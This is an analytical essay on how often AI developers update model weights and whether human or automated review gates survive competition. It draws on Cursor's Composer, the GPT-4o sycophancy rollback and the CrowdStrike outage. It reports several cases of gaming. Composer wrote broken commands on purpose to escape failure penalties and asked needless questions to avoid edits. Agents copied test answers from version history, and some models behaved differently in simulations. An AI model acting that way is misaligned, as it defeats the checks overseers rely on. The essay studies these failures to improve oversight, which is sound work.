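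A developer could also retrain from scratch periodically. For comparison, Li and colleagues trained seven models this way, with data cutoffs about two years apart, each on data from all the months up to its cutoff. Together the seven used 1.16 trillion tokens, while the best model updated monthly used 440 billion and so needed 2.6 times less computing. The monthly model predicted old pages about as well as the retrained models did, and current pages better, because the newest retrained model could be up to two years out of date.

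The monthly learner did this well only because half of each month's training text was replayed from earlier months. Without replay, its perplexity on older pages was 8.5% higher than that of a model trained on all 114 months at once, but with replay the difference was under 1%.

Monthly training also makes it less wasteful to reject an update at a review gate. Each monthly update used about 2.9 billion tokens, while the last model trained from scratch used 220 billion. A developer who discards one month's update loses little work and has less reason to release a doubtful one.

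### Which subjects age

The average combines subjects with very different results. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on later text than on text from the latest training month, for three-billion-weight models trained without replay. The percentages come from scores that Li and colleagues adjusted for how hard each month's text is to predict.

| Text | Rise in perplexity on later text |
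|---|---|
| Documentation for PyTorch | 19% |
| Web pages in general | 17% |
| News sites | 11% |
| Programming answers on Stack Overflow | 10% |
| Wikipedia pages | 4% |
| Documentation for NumPy | about 0% |
| Mathematics answers | –2% |

No single mixture of old and new training data suits every subject. Replay, which mixes older text back into training, improved scores for NumPy, a programming library released in 1995. It worsened scores for PyTorch, a library released in 2016, because much of the older text predates it. In mathematics, the early snapshots were the most useful, and models that kept training without replay lost some of what they had learned from them.

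For general web pages, the later text was on average almost four years newer than the model. If perplexity rose steadily, it rose by about 4% a year, so two extra weeks of review would add less than 0.2%. The ad ranker X-split Argus, by contrast, lost about 6% of its advantage every day.

Perplexity is a poor measure of whether a model knows a particular fact. Most words in an election report are the same whoever wins, so an older model can predict the report almost as well as a newer one and still name the wrong prime minister. Li and colleagues tried to build tests that marked answers right or wrong, but at the scale of their models the results were mostly noise.

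Waiting can even help with some facts. The models often did best on a given month's Wikipedia facts, both changed and unchanged, after training on web snapshots from years later. Li and colleagues suggest that the snapshots may pick up Wikipedia's contents late. If so, a developer who trained on the first snapshot after an event would gain less than the snapshot's date suggests.

### Facts

Samuel Hammond and Zvi Mowshowitz expect context and notes to cover nearly everything users need between releases. This is easy to test for news, because a model with frozen weights can search for articles published after its training ended. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the first three months of 2026 one day at a time and had models forecast 330 events reported by Al Jazeera. Each day the models could search a growing news archive, see which forecasts had come true, write notes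 and revise their predictions.

The best model, GPT-5.5, finished with 24.8% of its top answers correct. When the researchers stopped adding new articles to the archive, it got 17.9%. They also asked it each question separately on the day before the answer became known, with all earlier articles available, and it got 31.2%. If we treat this last figure as full use of the news, the model that followed events day by day captured

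(24.8 − 17.9) / (31.2 − 17.9) = 52%

of the benefit. The weights were identical in all three tests, so the other 48% is not a loss from delayed training. The model could have found the articles but failed to make full use of them.

One reason is that models stay too close to their earlier forecasts. Goel and colleagues gave several models the weakest model's poor forecasts as a starting point, then told them as events unfolded that they were scoring worse than if they had made no forecasts. The models improved over the three months, but all of them still scored below that baseline. Notes still helped, since all three models that the researchers tested without a memory did worse. It is unknown whether training on each day's news would have worked better, and the researchers suggest trying it next.

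Teaching a model new facts is harder when it can't search. Harrington and colleagues collected facts that changed between successive Wikipedia snapshots from November 2025 to February 2026. They taught these to a small model by several methods and also tested it on facts that had stayed the same. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much it overlapped with the correct one.

A method that rewrites the model's instructions learned the changes best, but scored only 0.24 on them. Its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26, because edits that added new facts also interfered with old ones. That score fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15, for one method that trains the weights, which pulls each new version towards the previous one's answers. This had helped to preserve skills, but it makes it harder to correct an old answer that has become wrong.

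Search avoids this problem because it doesn't require overwriting anything. For published facts, then, a model whose weights are updated slowly should lose little capability, as long as it can find the right article and will use it over what it learned in training.

### A firm's procedures

A firm's ways of working are harder to look up, because an agent (a model that carries out tasks using software tools) often has to discover them by trial and error. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct comparison of memory and weight training for this kind of learning. The researchers gave a model with nine billion weights 109 tasks in four environments: a code repository, a set of office-style apps, a simulated laboratory and a financial database. Tasks in the same environment shared many features, such as how the repository was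 organised or how the apps worked.

The agent made 16 attempts at each new task, and the researchers scored the attempts before the agent could learn from them. In the memory version, the software then put transcripts of successful attempts into the agent's context until the context was full. In the weights version, the researchers trained the model after each round with the reinforcement learning method GRPO. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

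| Environment | No learning | Weights only | Memory only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository | 13.4 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| Apps | 57.7 | 61.3 | 78.2 | 74.5 |
| Laboratory | 15.6 | 31.8 | 53.2 | 58.1 |
| Database | 28.5 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Average | 28.8 | 37.0 | 49.4 | 51.6 |

Immediate weight updates added 8.2 points without memory but only 2.2 with it. The standard errors of the two scores with memory (1.0 and 1.3) are large enough that the true gain there could be close to zero. A firm that used this memory while reviewing its new weights would therefore lose about two successes per hundred attempts.

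The loss depends on how good the memory is. When the software also kept failed attempts, and stopped adding new ones once its memory was full, memory alone reached only 43.5%. With that memory, weight updates added 6.3 points and helped in all 20 pairs of runs.

The task sequences were also short, with between 21 and 44 tasks in each environment. In the database environment, which had the most tasks, weight training alone did about as well as memory alone. This may be specific to databases, or weight training may matter more as experience builds up. *Continual-ARC* (2026), a benchmark whose developers screened about 200 earlier benchmarks and methods, reports that nobody has yet compared memory with weight training on recurring tasks, which make up most office work.

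Larger models also have plenty left to learn. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested leading models on six kinds of work, from sales forecasting to software engineering. They ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on every problem, and calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

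A system that scores 40 out of 100 when it starts fresh and 55 with experience has gained 15 of the 60 points available, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in context, gained 25.4%. Asawa and colleagues did not test weight training, so we don't know how much of the remaining three-quarters it could have gained.

Elaborate memory systems mostly did no better than keeping the full history. With GPT-5.4, the full history gave a gain of 20.1% and cost $18.40 a run, while a system that maintains a written playbook gained 8.6% and cost $62.80. Mem0, which extracts short memories and retrieves the relevant ones, matched the full history at 20.2%. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its own notes instead of the history, its gain fell to 18.2%. These results suggest that writing useful notes is harder than finding room for them. A firm's history will eventually outgrow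 the context, however, and from then on how well memory makes up for a delayed model update will depend on the quality of the notes.

### Skills that are hard to write down

Memory did not help in an experiment in *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026). A small model received complicated rules, and a second model tried to talk it into breaking them, changing tactics as the small model improved. The untrained model kept to the rules 27.2% of the time, and 24.1% of the time when its context included examples from earlier conversations. With the best method of weight training, the model kept to them 75.2% of the time.

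The model's instructions already contained the rules, so it had no missing information to look up. It needed to get better at applying them under pressure, which reading about earlier attempts apparently didn't teach it. If this result holds more widely, updating weights slowly would mean losing a lot of capability wherever attackers adapt within days.

Fallah and colleagues provide limited evidence, because they tested one small model on one task, using a system they had built themselves. Their best training method was self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the answers it would give if it had already seen the feedback. When Mirtaheri and colleagues used a version of this method without memory, it lowered the average success rate from 28.8% to 27.1%.

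Weak patterns spread over many cases are also difficult to put into words. Harrington and colleagues trained a model on companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year after another, to predict whether each share price would rise in the following 30 days. The method that pulls each version of the model towards the last one eventually reached about 62% accuracy on later years, compared with about 50% for guessing. Rewriting the model's instructions instead produced general advice about financial analysis and made predictions for later years worse. Share prices are noisy, so the 62% needs confirmation. Even if it holds up, waiting a few weeks for approval is acceptable when the pattern takes years of reports to learn.

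Biddulph and Carroll (2026) propose using prompt optimization to keep learned strategies readable. A second model takes the first model's questions, answers and rewards and writes better standing instructions for it, so the rewards change the instructions instead of the weights. A reviewer can read the new instructions to see what the model has learned.

Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that prompt optimization performs worse than weight-based reinforcement learning, and that one set of instructions probably can't hold every useful strategy. The gap seems to depend on the task, since they also cite a study in which prompt optimization beat reinforcement learning on fixed training data. A developer might accept somewhat lower performance for an update that someone can review in an afternoon.

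Another approach gives each skill its own document. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes several systems that train these documents and leave the agent's weights frozen. One combines lessons from many recorded attempts into a single file. This suits a skill that consists of steps, such as closing a firm's accounts, better than one that consists of judgement.

### A user's preferences

None of these benchmarks tests how well a model learns what one person likes, although users would probably notice this kind of learning first. A one-line note can capture a simple preference, such as a date format, but taste is harder to capture that way, as Dwarkesh Patel found with Claude Code's summaries.

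Faster updates to a shared model wouldn't help Patel much, since another user may have the opposite taste. To match his taste, the developer would have to train separate weights for him, and would need enough examples to do it. Until then, he loses almost nothing if the shared model spends three weeks in review, because the new version wouldn't have learned his taste.

### Same weights, different behaviour

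A slow review of the weights reduces capability less when memory does more to keep the system up to date in the meantime. But more of the system's behaviour then comes from text that the reviewers of the weights have never seen.

In Mirtaheri and colleagues' database tasks, an agent could run a trial query before submitting its answer. The agent skipped this check more often as its memory filled up. On the last task of one run, it submitted an answer immediately in all 16 attempts, while the same model without memory always ran a query first. Its success rate across all the database tasks still rose, so a developer watching only that number would have seen an improvement. The agent also submitted more wrong answers, because it left fewer tasks unfinished.

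Training the weights while the agent used its memory restored much of the checking. Delaying weight updates can therefore do more harm than the 2.2 points show, if agents work less carefully in the meantime.

A review gate can also misjudge new weights if it tests them with an empty memory. On the app tasks, weight training raised the model's score from 57.7% to 61.3% when it had no memory, so a gate that tested it that way would have approved it. With memory, the same training method lowered the score from 78.2% to 74.5%. That drop is within the margin of error, and a gate could only find out whether it was real by testing with the memory loaded.

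Old notes can also keep a model from correcting itself. Goel and colleagues saw models treat explanations and lessons from their own notes as established truth, then make overconfident mistakes. In one task designed by Asawa and colleagues, the database's table names and formats change halfway through. They report that models often held on to early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. *Continual-ARC* cites a study in which a memory that the model kept rewriting improved performance at first, then made it worse.

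These experiments are evidence that memory changes what agents believe and how carefully they work. None of them measured whether months of notes make a model less honest or more willing to help with something dangerous, which is what safety reviewers most need to know. For example, after several legitimate requests, CodeBot might note that this team's security work is authorised. From the next session on, it could help anyone on the team attack a system, even though its weights would still be the ones the evaluators approved.

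### Reading, editing and deleting notes

The usual reply is that people can inspect text. Biddulph would like future learning agents to resemble Claude Code, which stores its memories in plain language. A person can open the file, find the line about authorised security work, and correct or delete it, which nobody can do with a pattern in the weights. If a firm must let some learning take effect without review, it is much safer to keep that learning in text.

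Someone has to read the notes, though. In the example from *When Memories Get Good*, an agent writing at the heavy rate produces 10,000 tokens a day, or about 23 pages. At a tenth of that rate, it produces a little over two pages a day, which one careful employee could read. A developer with millions of users could not read all their notes, and many customers would not want it to.

A reviewer can also understand everything in a note and still miss how it changes the agent's behavior. In the database tasks, the memory consisted of transcripts of the agent's own successful attempts. Nobody had written an instruction to skip the trial query, so a reviewer looking for bad advice would have found only correct solutions. The researchers saw the change in behavior when they counted how often the agent checked its work.

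Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should track how a system's behaviour changes as it learns, instead of testing a single frozen version. A developer could do this for memory by taking a sample of memory files that customers had agreed to share, loading each one into the approved model and repeating the safety tests every week. Notes would still take effect at once, so users would keep the benefit of fast learning. But a harmful note would be in use for half a week on average before the next round of tests began, and most customers' files would never be tested.

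## Cursor's five-hour update cycle

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, is the clearest public example of a company that changes a language model's weights every few hours and still tests each version before release. It started with Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next edit, and in March 2026 described the same approach for Composer, a much larger model that carries out whole programming tasks. Nearly all the evidence comes from Cursor, which has a commercial interest in the results.

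### Two hours for autocomplete

Whenever a programmer types or moves the cursor, Tab predicts the next change. If it is confident enough, it shows a suggestion that the programmer can accept with one key. According to Shomil Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. The team wanted fewer bad suggestions, so it designed a reward that favours silence when a suggestion will probably fail. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

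0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%.

The training method needs on-policy data, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can collect the next batch of suggestions. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours, enough time for 25 to 33 million requests.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before, and the benefit was fewer interruptions. If they had previously accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions, the number they rejected would have fallen from 75 to 54.

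None of this shows that Cursor needed a two-hour cycle. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new model for Copilot, a competing assistant, raised the acceptance rate by 12%. For a related feature that predicts the next edit, GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month. It tests each one offline, then with its own staff, and then in an A/B experiment, which gives different groups of users different versions. We can't rank the two companies by these percentages, because they started from different models, but GitHub made its gains with a much longer review.

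### From users' sessions to new weights

Composer reads files, edits code and runs commands, often over dozens of steps. In the five-hour cycle that Jackson and colleagues describe, Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's sessions with the current version of Composer and turns users' responses into rewards. It uses the rewards to update all the model's weights, then runs the new version through its evaluation suites. If there are no significant regressions, Cursor releases the new version and starts collecting again.

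Cursor does most of Composer's training in simulated programming environments. It can simulate a programmer's computer quite accurately, but the programmer is much harder to simulate. Training on real sessions avoids that problem but provides a noisier signal. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which helped build Composer's training infrastructure, explains that a model in simulation can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, so the developer can compare the attempts. A real request produces only one attempt. If it goes badly, the answer may have been poor or the task may have been hard, so Cursor needs large batches to average out differences in task difficulty.

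Cursor, too, updates quickly mainly because it needs on-policy data. With a slow review gate, it could still get that data by waiting for each release before collecting the next batch, but it would complete fewer rounds of training.

Cursor already gives up some efficiency to keep its data fresh. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that the processors sit idle for much of each live training cycle. He also said that a model must be good before live training can begin, because people won't use a bad one or give feedback on it. Dzhulgakov described the live stage as a final addition to an already good model.

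The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a large gain from offline training. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, which scored 36.0% on CursorBench, the company's private test of programming tasks. Cursor trained it further on code and then on simulated tasks, and the resulting model, Composer 2, scored 61.3%.

### What the A/B results measure

Jackson and colleagues report three results from live tests of an updated Composer 1.5:

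| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

If these are relative changes, and users used to send a dissatisfied reply after one request in ten, the update prevented about three such replies per thousand requests. Most users would not notice, but Cursor has enough users for the change to matter.

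The tests compare an updated model with its predecessor. No group of users received a model given the same training on a slower schedule, so the results don't measure the value of a five-hour cycle. They give the gain from fast updates (the denominator of the retained share) but not the gain from slower ones (the numerator). Jackson and colleagues also don't report how many updates produced the gains or how long they took.

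Cursor could perhaps have achieved part of the 10.3% reduction in response time without live feedback. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a penalty in simulated training for long answers and repeated tool use. This penalty increases more with each extra step on an easy task than on one that already takes hundreds of steps, so the model learns to finish simple requests quickly.

Cursor could measure the value of frequent updates by giving one group of users weekly updates from the same training method. It already runs A/B tests between versions, so it has most of what it needs for this experiment.

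### Two ways to avoid a bad score

A model in training may find a way to raise its reward without doing what its developer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from Composer's live training.

Composer uses tools by writing commands in a set format. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid command. Composer learned to write a broken command deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, because the failure then didn't count against it. Suppose success earns 1, failure loses 1, and a discarded example has the same effect as a reward of zero. If Composer succeeds with probability p, the expected reward for trying is

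p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

so breaking the command pays whenever p is below 50%. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken commands as failures. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered it.

In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function didn't discourage questions however many Composer asked, and the share of responses that contained edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the fall through its monitoring and changed the reward.

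Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, but Cursor intended the effect there. A programmer loses little when autocomplete suggests nothing, but loses more when Composer avoids a repair they asked for.

Jackson and colleagues think reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to hide. They argue that a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users have work to finish and will object, so each attempted hack acts as a bug report. This argument is good when users notice the fault and the reward penalizes it. It is much weaker for a security hole that nobody finds for months, or for flattery, since the trial users of OpenAI's April 2025 update liked the flattering model.

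### What an automated gate can miss

An automated gate is fast enough for a five-hour cycle and will usually stop a version that suddenly fails at ordinary tasks, but a gradual change can get past it. Cursor noticed the falling edit rate by watching it over time, so versions with the habit had presumably passed the tests and reached users.

Jackson and colleagues describe the tests as a check that a new version isn't worse than the previous one. Suppose each version makes 1% fewer edits than the one before, and the gate allows a drop of up to 2%. Every version passes. After five days and 24 releases, the total drop is

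1 − 0.99²⁴ = 21%

If the gate also compared each version with the one from the start of the week, it would block the third release, when the total drop reached almost 3%. A developer can add this second comparison without slowing the cycle much.

The gate also needs to test the right behaviour. The technical report lists tests of how Composer handles ambiguous requests and interruptions, and of whether it avoids editing code when the user has only asked a question. A model that never edited anything could do well on that last test. *Recursive Model Improvement* (Robinson, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 Cursor also had evaluations of when a model should ask for clarification and when it should trust the user. Such tests could catch the old habit if it returned, but the next loophole may involve behaviour nobody has thought to measure. During Composer 2's simulated training, for example, the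 model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at one stage it stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor watches for such habits and sometimes adds new rewards to correct them.

A model can also pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Robinson describes agents that searched a project's version history for the solution, or looked online for copies of a public test that included the answers. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another task, it decompiled a program to reconstruct the interface it needed. Cursor found these tricks with AI-based monitoring tools.

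Cassano adds that models can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behave differently in it. This is a serious problem for any gate built from simulations, because good behaviour in simulation may not carry over to users. Cursor tries to reduce the difference by running its evaluations on a copy of its production system. It also takes most CursorBench tasks from its own code, which it keeps out of training.

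Even good tests become outdated, and Naman Jain (2026) explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that Cursor refreshes CursorBench every few months. At one release every five hours, Cursor would run about 430 versions through the same tests in three months. Jain also says that experiments on live traffic catch regressions that the offline tests miss, such as answers that look correct to an automated grader but feel worse to a programmer.

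However, live experiments are too slow to use for approving each update in a five-hour cycle. If 10% of requests draw a dissatisfied reply, Cursor would need about 150,000 requests in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 3.13% relative change in that rate. If a single update has a tenth of that effect, Cursor would need a hundred times as many requests, or 15 million per group. The combined effect of many updates is much easier to detect.

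Cursor could therefore keep its automated gate for every release and have people compare the current version each week with the last one they approved. A harmful change that built up between reviews could still be in use for several days. That delay may be acceptable if the model has started asking too many questions, but not if it has started helping people attack computer systems.

### Adding a day or a week of human review

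The delay would be longer if people had to approve every version before release. Suppose Cursor added this step to the end of its cycle and kept its data on-policy by collecting new sessions only after each release:

| Human review | Full cycle | Releases in 60 days | Added average staleness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 hours | 288 | – |
| 1 day | 29 hours | 50 | 1.5 days |
| 1 week | 173 hours | 8 | 10.5 days |

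The last column adds the review time to both the delay D and the interval T in the earlier formula, D + T/2. Sixty days is roughly how long Composer 2 was Cursor's newest model. It came out in March 2026, and Composer 2.5 followed on 18 May, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026).

How much capability Cursor would lose depends on whether each update needs the one before it. If the gains in Composer 1.5 took 30 updates, each building on the last, they would take about six days on the present cycle. Adding a day of review to each update would make that 36 days, and adding a week would make it 216 days, by which time Cursor would probably have replaced the model.

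If the gains depended mainly on the amount of feedback, a slower cycle would lose much less, because each update could draw on a week of sessions. Some of those sessions would come from the version before the one under review. A lag of one version seemed harmless in the DORA experiment, but Cassano says Cursor makes very large updates, so its data may become less useful sooner.

Cursor could also keep training while it waited for approval. If review took a week, the version in training would be about 34 updates ahead of the one in use, and reviewers would receive almost five new candidates a day. Most companies couldn't examine that many by hand, so they would have to review only a sample or rely on automated tests for most candidates.

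### When tasks take longer

Cursor doesn't expect the cycle to stay this short. Jackson and colleagues say users usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit, because most interactions are still brief. They expect future agents to work in the background and ask for input every few hours or less often. Feedback will then arrive more slowly, but Cursor will learn more from each response, because the user will be judging a finished piece of work. Cassano said Cursor was temporarily shortening the interval to find stable training settings, and would have to lengthen it again as tasks grew.

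Review would slow the cycle proportionally less if tasks took longer. If feedback took a day to arrive and the rest of the cycle took four hours, a cycle would last 28 hours. Adding a day of human review would extend it to 52 hours, less than twice as long. The same review would make today's five-hour cycle almost six times as long.

Cursor's later accounts emphasize training before release more. The Composer 2.5 announcement describes harder simulated tasks and new training methods but gives no interval for live updates. Robinson says user ratings and A/B tests still help Cursor decide what to improve. But he expects the largest gains in speed from the loop in which models practise difficult tasks and Cursor evaluates each new version, which can continue without a release.

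## The case that competition and user demand will remove the gates

Cursor has updated a coding model every five hours, and a competitor that reviews each update for weeks would have to explain the wait to its customers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calls the pressure towards continual learning immense, because users want models that adapt to them and stay current, and businesses want models that improve from feedback. Dwarkesh Patel expects the public to see a broken early version of continual learning well before one that learns as people do, because developers gain by releasing any innovation quickly.

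The prediction could hold even if every developer thinks review has value. One developer only has to find that it loses more by waiting than it gains from review. Once it shortens its review, every other developer loses more by waiting.

### When dropping a gate pays

A developer gains by dropping a gate when the value of the time saved exceeds the harm it expects the gate to prevent:

D × v > p × c × L

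Here D is the delay in days, v is what the developer earns from each day an update arrives sooner, p is the chance that an update is bad, c is the share of bad updates the gate catches, and L is the developer's loss when a bad update reaches users.

Take an invented example. CodeBot's developer reviews each update for three days, and would earn $20,000 for each day it saved. One update in twenty is bad, the gate catches four in five of those, and a bad update that slips through costs the developer $2 million in refunds and lost customers. The two sides are then

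time saved: 3 × $20,000 = $60,000

harm prevented: 0.05 × 0.8 × $2,000,000 = $80,000

so the developer keeps the gate. Then a rival starts to release similar updates without review. For every day that CodeBot lags behind, ten customers worth $1,000 each now leave. This raises v to $30,000 and the price of a three-day review to $90,000, so the developer gains by dropping the gate, although its updates are no safer than before.

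If both companies drop their gates, neither loses customers to the other by being slow. Each gains $60,000 from faster updates and loses $80,000 to bad ones, which leaves it $20,000 worse off per update than when both had gates. But neither will bring its gate back alone, because that would cost $90,000 and prevent only $80,000 of harm.

The developer also counts only the harm it pays for. Suppose a bad update costs other people a further $3 million. The gate then prevents an average of $200,000 of harm per update, more than twice the price of the review, but the developer would still profit from removing the gate.

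But a developer can also run only part of the review. Suppose the first day of tests catches 60% of bad updates, and the other two days raise this to 80%. The table shows how much better off the developer is per update than with no gate.

| Review | No fast rival | Fast rival |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | $20,000 | –$10,000 |
| 1 day | $40,000 | $30,000 |

The one-day review is the best choice in both columns, so with these numbers the developer would cut its review to one day whether or not it had a rival. Competition may therefore shorten gates more often than it removes them. The developer would probably first cut the days when people try out the model at length, since automated tests finish sooner. OpenAI's expert testers were doing this slow kind of work when they sensed that something was wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025.

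### Open models and private updates

Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can then run or retrain them without permission. This means that rivals can include people who aren't companies with products to protect. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that open models could set off a race that closed developers would otherwise avoid.

According to the essay, companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public a model whose weights can drift without limit in ways nobody can read. The risks are obvious enough to deter them, and a model that learns through readable notes might be able to do most white-collar work anyway. But the essay predicts that once continual learning is common, someone will release an open model with unrestricted updates. If that model is far more capable than the restricted ones, closed developers will have a reason to follow,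 even if they would rather not.

Whether competition removes the gates depends mostly on the size of the capability gap, which seems to vary with the task. In tests by Mirtaheri and colleagues, weight updates added little for agents with a good memory, and few customers would leave a trusted supplier for such a small gain. Weight training helped far more in an experiment by Fallah and colleagues, where a model had to keep to its rules under pressure. If many valuable tasks resemble that one, closed developers could find it hard to keep their gates.

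Even a large gap may not be enough to draw users to an open model. One that starts well behind the best closed model has to learn enough to make up the difference before it attracts anyone. Whoever runs it is also responsible for the consequences of what it learns, with no supplier to blame. That might deter a bank but not a small software firm with an urgent deadline.

Regulators could unintentionally add to the pressure. The essay's guess that companies would keep unrestricted learners in-house assumes that regulators don't object to a wide gap between the models a company uses and those it sells. If they did object, a company could narrow the gap by releasing the learner.

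Private use is also subject to competition, though. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, competes with a Chinese company and several American ones, and the more of its own research it automates, the faster it can go. Its staff rarely finish training a model in the ordinary sense, because they keep training it on new data and patching its weaknesses. By early 2027 they update the weights of their leading model every day.

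A gate before public release does not slow these daily updates. The company's own researchers are the first to use each new version, and faster updates speed up their research, which could be worth far more per day than any customer's subscription. If the company released a public version every 74 days, the average interval in Anthropic's Opus line, its staff would use about 74 versions between public reviews. *AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story, so it is evidence only of what its writers find plausible. Daily updates also leave time for some review, since automated tests can run overnight.

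### An update that users liked

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented case of an AI developer releasing a model despite its own reviewers' doubts. OpenAI mentions no rival or deadline in its account of the decision. The pressure came from users, who liked the new model but had not asked for anything faster.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer to the better one.

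OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this work was yet part of the release process. The expert testers who felt that the model was slightly off did not name flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. The update had good test scores and trial users liked it, so OpenAI released it despite these few testers' impressions, a decision it later called wrong.

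The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. OpenAI watched the early reactions for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. The rollback began on Monday. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier statement on the fault, reports 500 million weekly ChatGPT users.

Users' ratings helped to train the model, and the trial group's ratings then helped to get it released. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a trial that measures approval, so a larger trial of the same kind would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the faulty model. In the inequality, c was close to zero for this fault, though it may have been higher for others.

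The testers' impressions were the only independent check, and they were easy to overrule. A reviewer who says a model feels wrong can't quantify that, while the people who want to release it have charts. This imbalance doesn't depend on competition, but competition would make it worse, because those who want to release the model could also quantify the losses from another week's delay.

OpenAI responded by making its gate stricter. It promised to treat deception, unreliability, personality problems and similar issues as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence is people's impressions and even if user trials look good. It also said it would add tests for flattery to its release process and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model earlier.

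OpenAI had expected this update to be fairly subtle and hadn't announced it in advance. One of its conclusions was that no launch is small. A developer that makes five major updates a year can follow that rule, but one that updates its model every five hours can't give each update the attention of a major release.

### Around the gate

A firm can keep a strict gate and still send its most frequent changes through a different channel. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike did so until July 2024. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update to Falcon, the program that watches customers' computers for signs of attack. One kind was a new version of the program, which CrowdStrike tested automatically and manually, then released to its own staff, then to customers who had volunteered to get it early, and then to everyone else. Customers could choose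 to stay one or two versions behind.

CrowdStrike released new detection rules much faster. It classed them as configuration data because they contained no code, and sent them out whenever attackers changed their methods. Each rule had to pass an automatic check, and the company stress-tested each new type of rule. But it did not release the rules to a small group of computers first, and TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that they had not gone through the same internal tests and reviews as the software.

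At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out two new rules for its Falcon security software, one of which made Windows crash. The company withdrew it 78 minutes later, but that did not fix the machines that had already loaded it. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the definition for this type of rule, which listed 21 inputs, and the program, which supplied only 20. In every test and every earlier rule, the 21st field had accepted any value, so the program had never needed to read it. The new rule required a particular value, so the program tried to read a 21st input beyond the end of its list, and the computer crashed. The automatic check had missed the problem because it was also written for 21 inputs.

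CrowdStrike had relied partly on the record of four earlier rules of the same type, which had worked well between March and late April. None of them had used the 21st field, so their success was no evidence that using that field was safe. Anyone who releases updates every few hours will soon have a much longer record of success and will be tempted to lower their estimate of p because of it. But that record is evidence only about the kinds of fault that earlier updates could have triggered.

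Speed matters in security because an attack can spread while a new rule is being tested. But CrowdStrike's fast channel, built for emergencies, also carried routine changes. The update of 19 July was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, and delaying it a few hours would probably have done little harm. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of customers' computers, waited two hours, and noticed the fault as quickly as it did, 99 of every 100 affected computers would have been spared.

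After the outage, CrowdStrike added staged release to its fast channel. A new rule now goes to a small test group and then to successively larger ones, with a pause after each step to collect data. Customers can decide when and where to accept new rules, and CrowdStrike tests every rule instead of only the first of its type. The outage supports a narrower version of the prediction, in which a firm that needs to act fast exempts some changes from review and then gets used to sending most changes that way. It isn't an example of competition removing a gate, because the fast channel had never had staged release.

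Changing a language model's standing instructions or notes is already a fast way to change its behavior. OpenAI did this when it rewrote GPT-4o's instructions on the Sunday night before it rolled back the model. If reviewing new weights takes too long, a developer under pressure can keep the review in place and make more of its changes through instructions and notes.

### What approval boards catch

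The evidence so far concerns single failures, but thousands of firms release software without failures that make the news. DORA's *Accelerate* (2019) is the best-known attempt to find out whether approval makes their releases safer. DORA, a Google Cloud research group unrelated to the AI training system of the same name, surveyed almost 1,000 people who work in or near software development.

Survey respondents reported how often their organisations released software, how long a finished change took to reach users, how long they needed to recover from a failure and what percentage of changes failed. The researchers used the answers to sort teams into four groups. Teams in the top group released several times a day and reported that at most 15% of changes failed. The typical team in the lowest group released between once a month and once every six months, and reported failure rates of 46% to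 60%.

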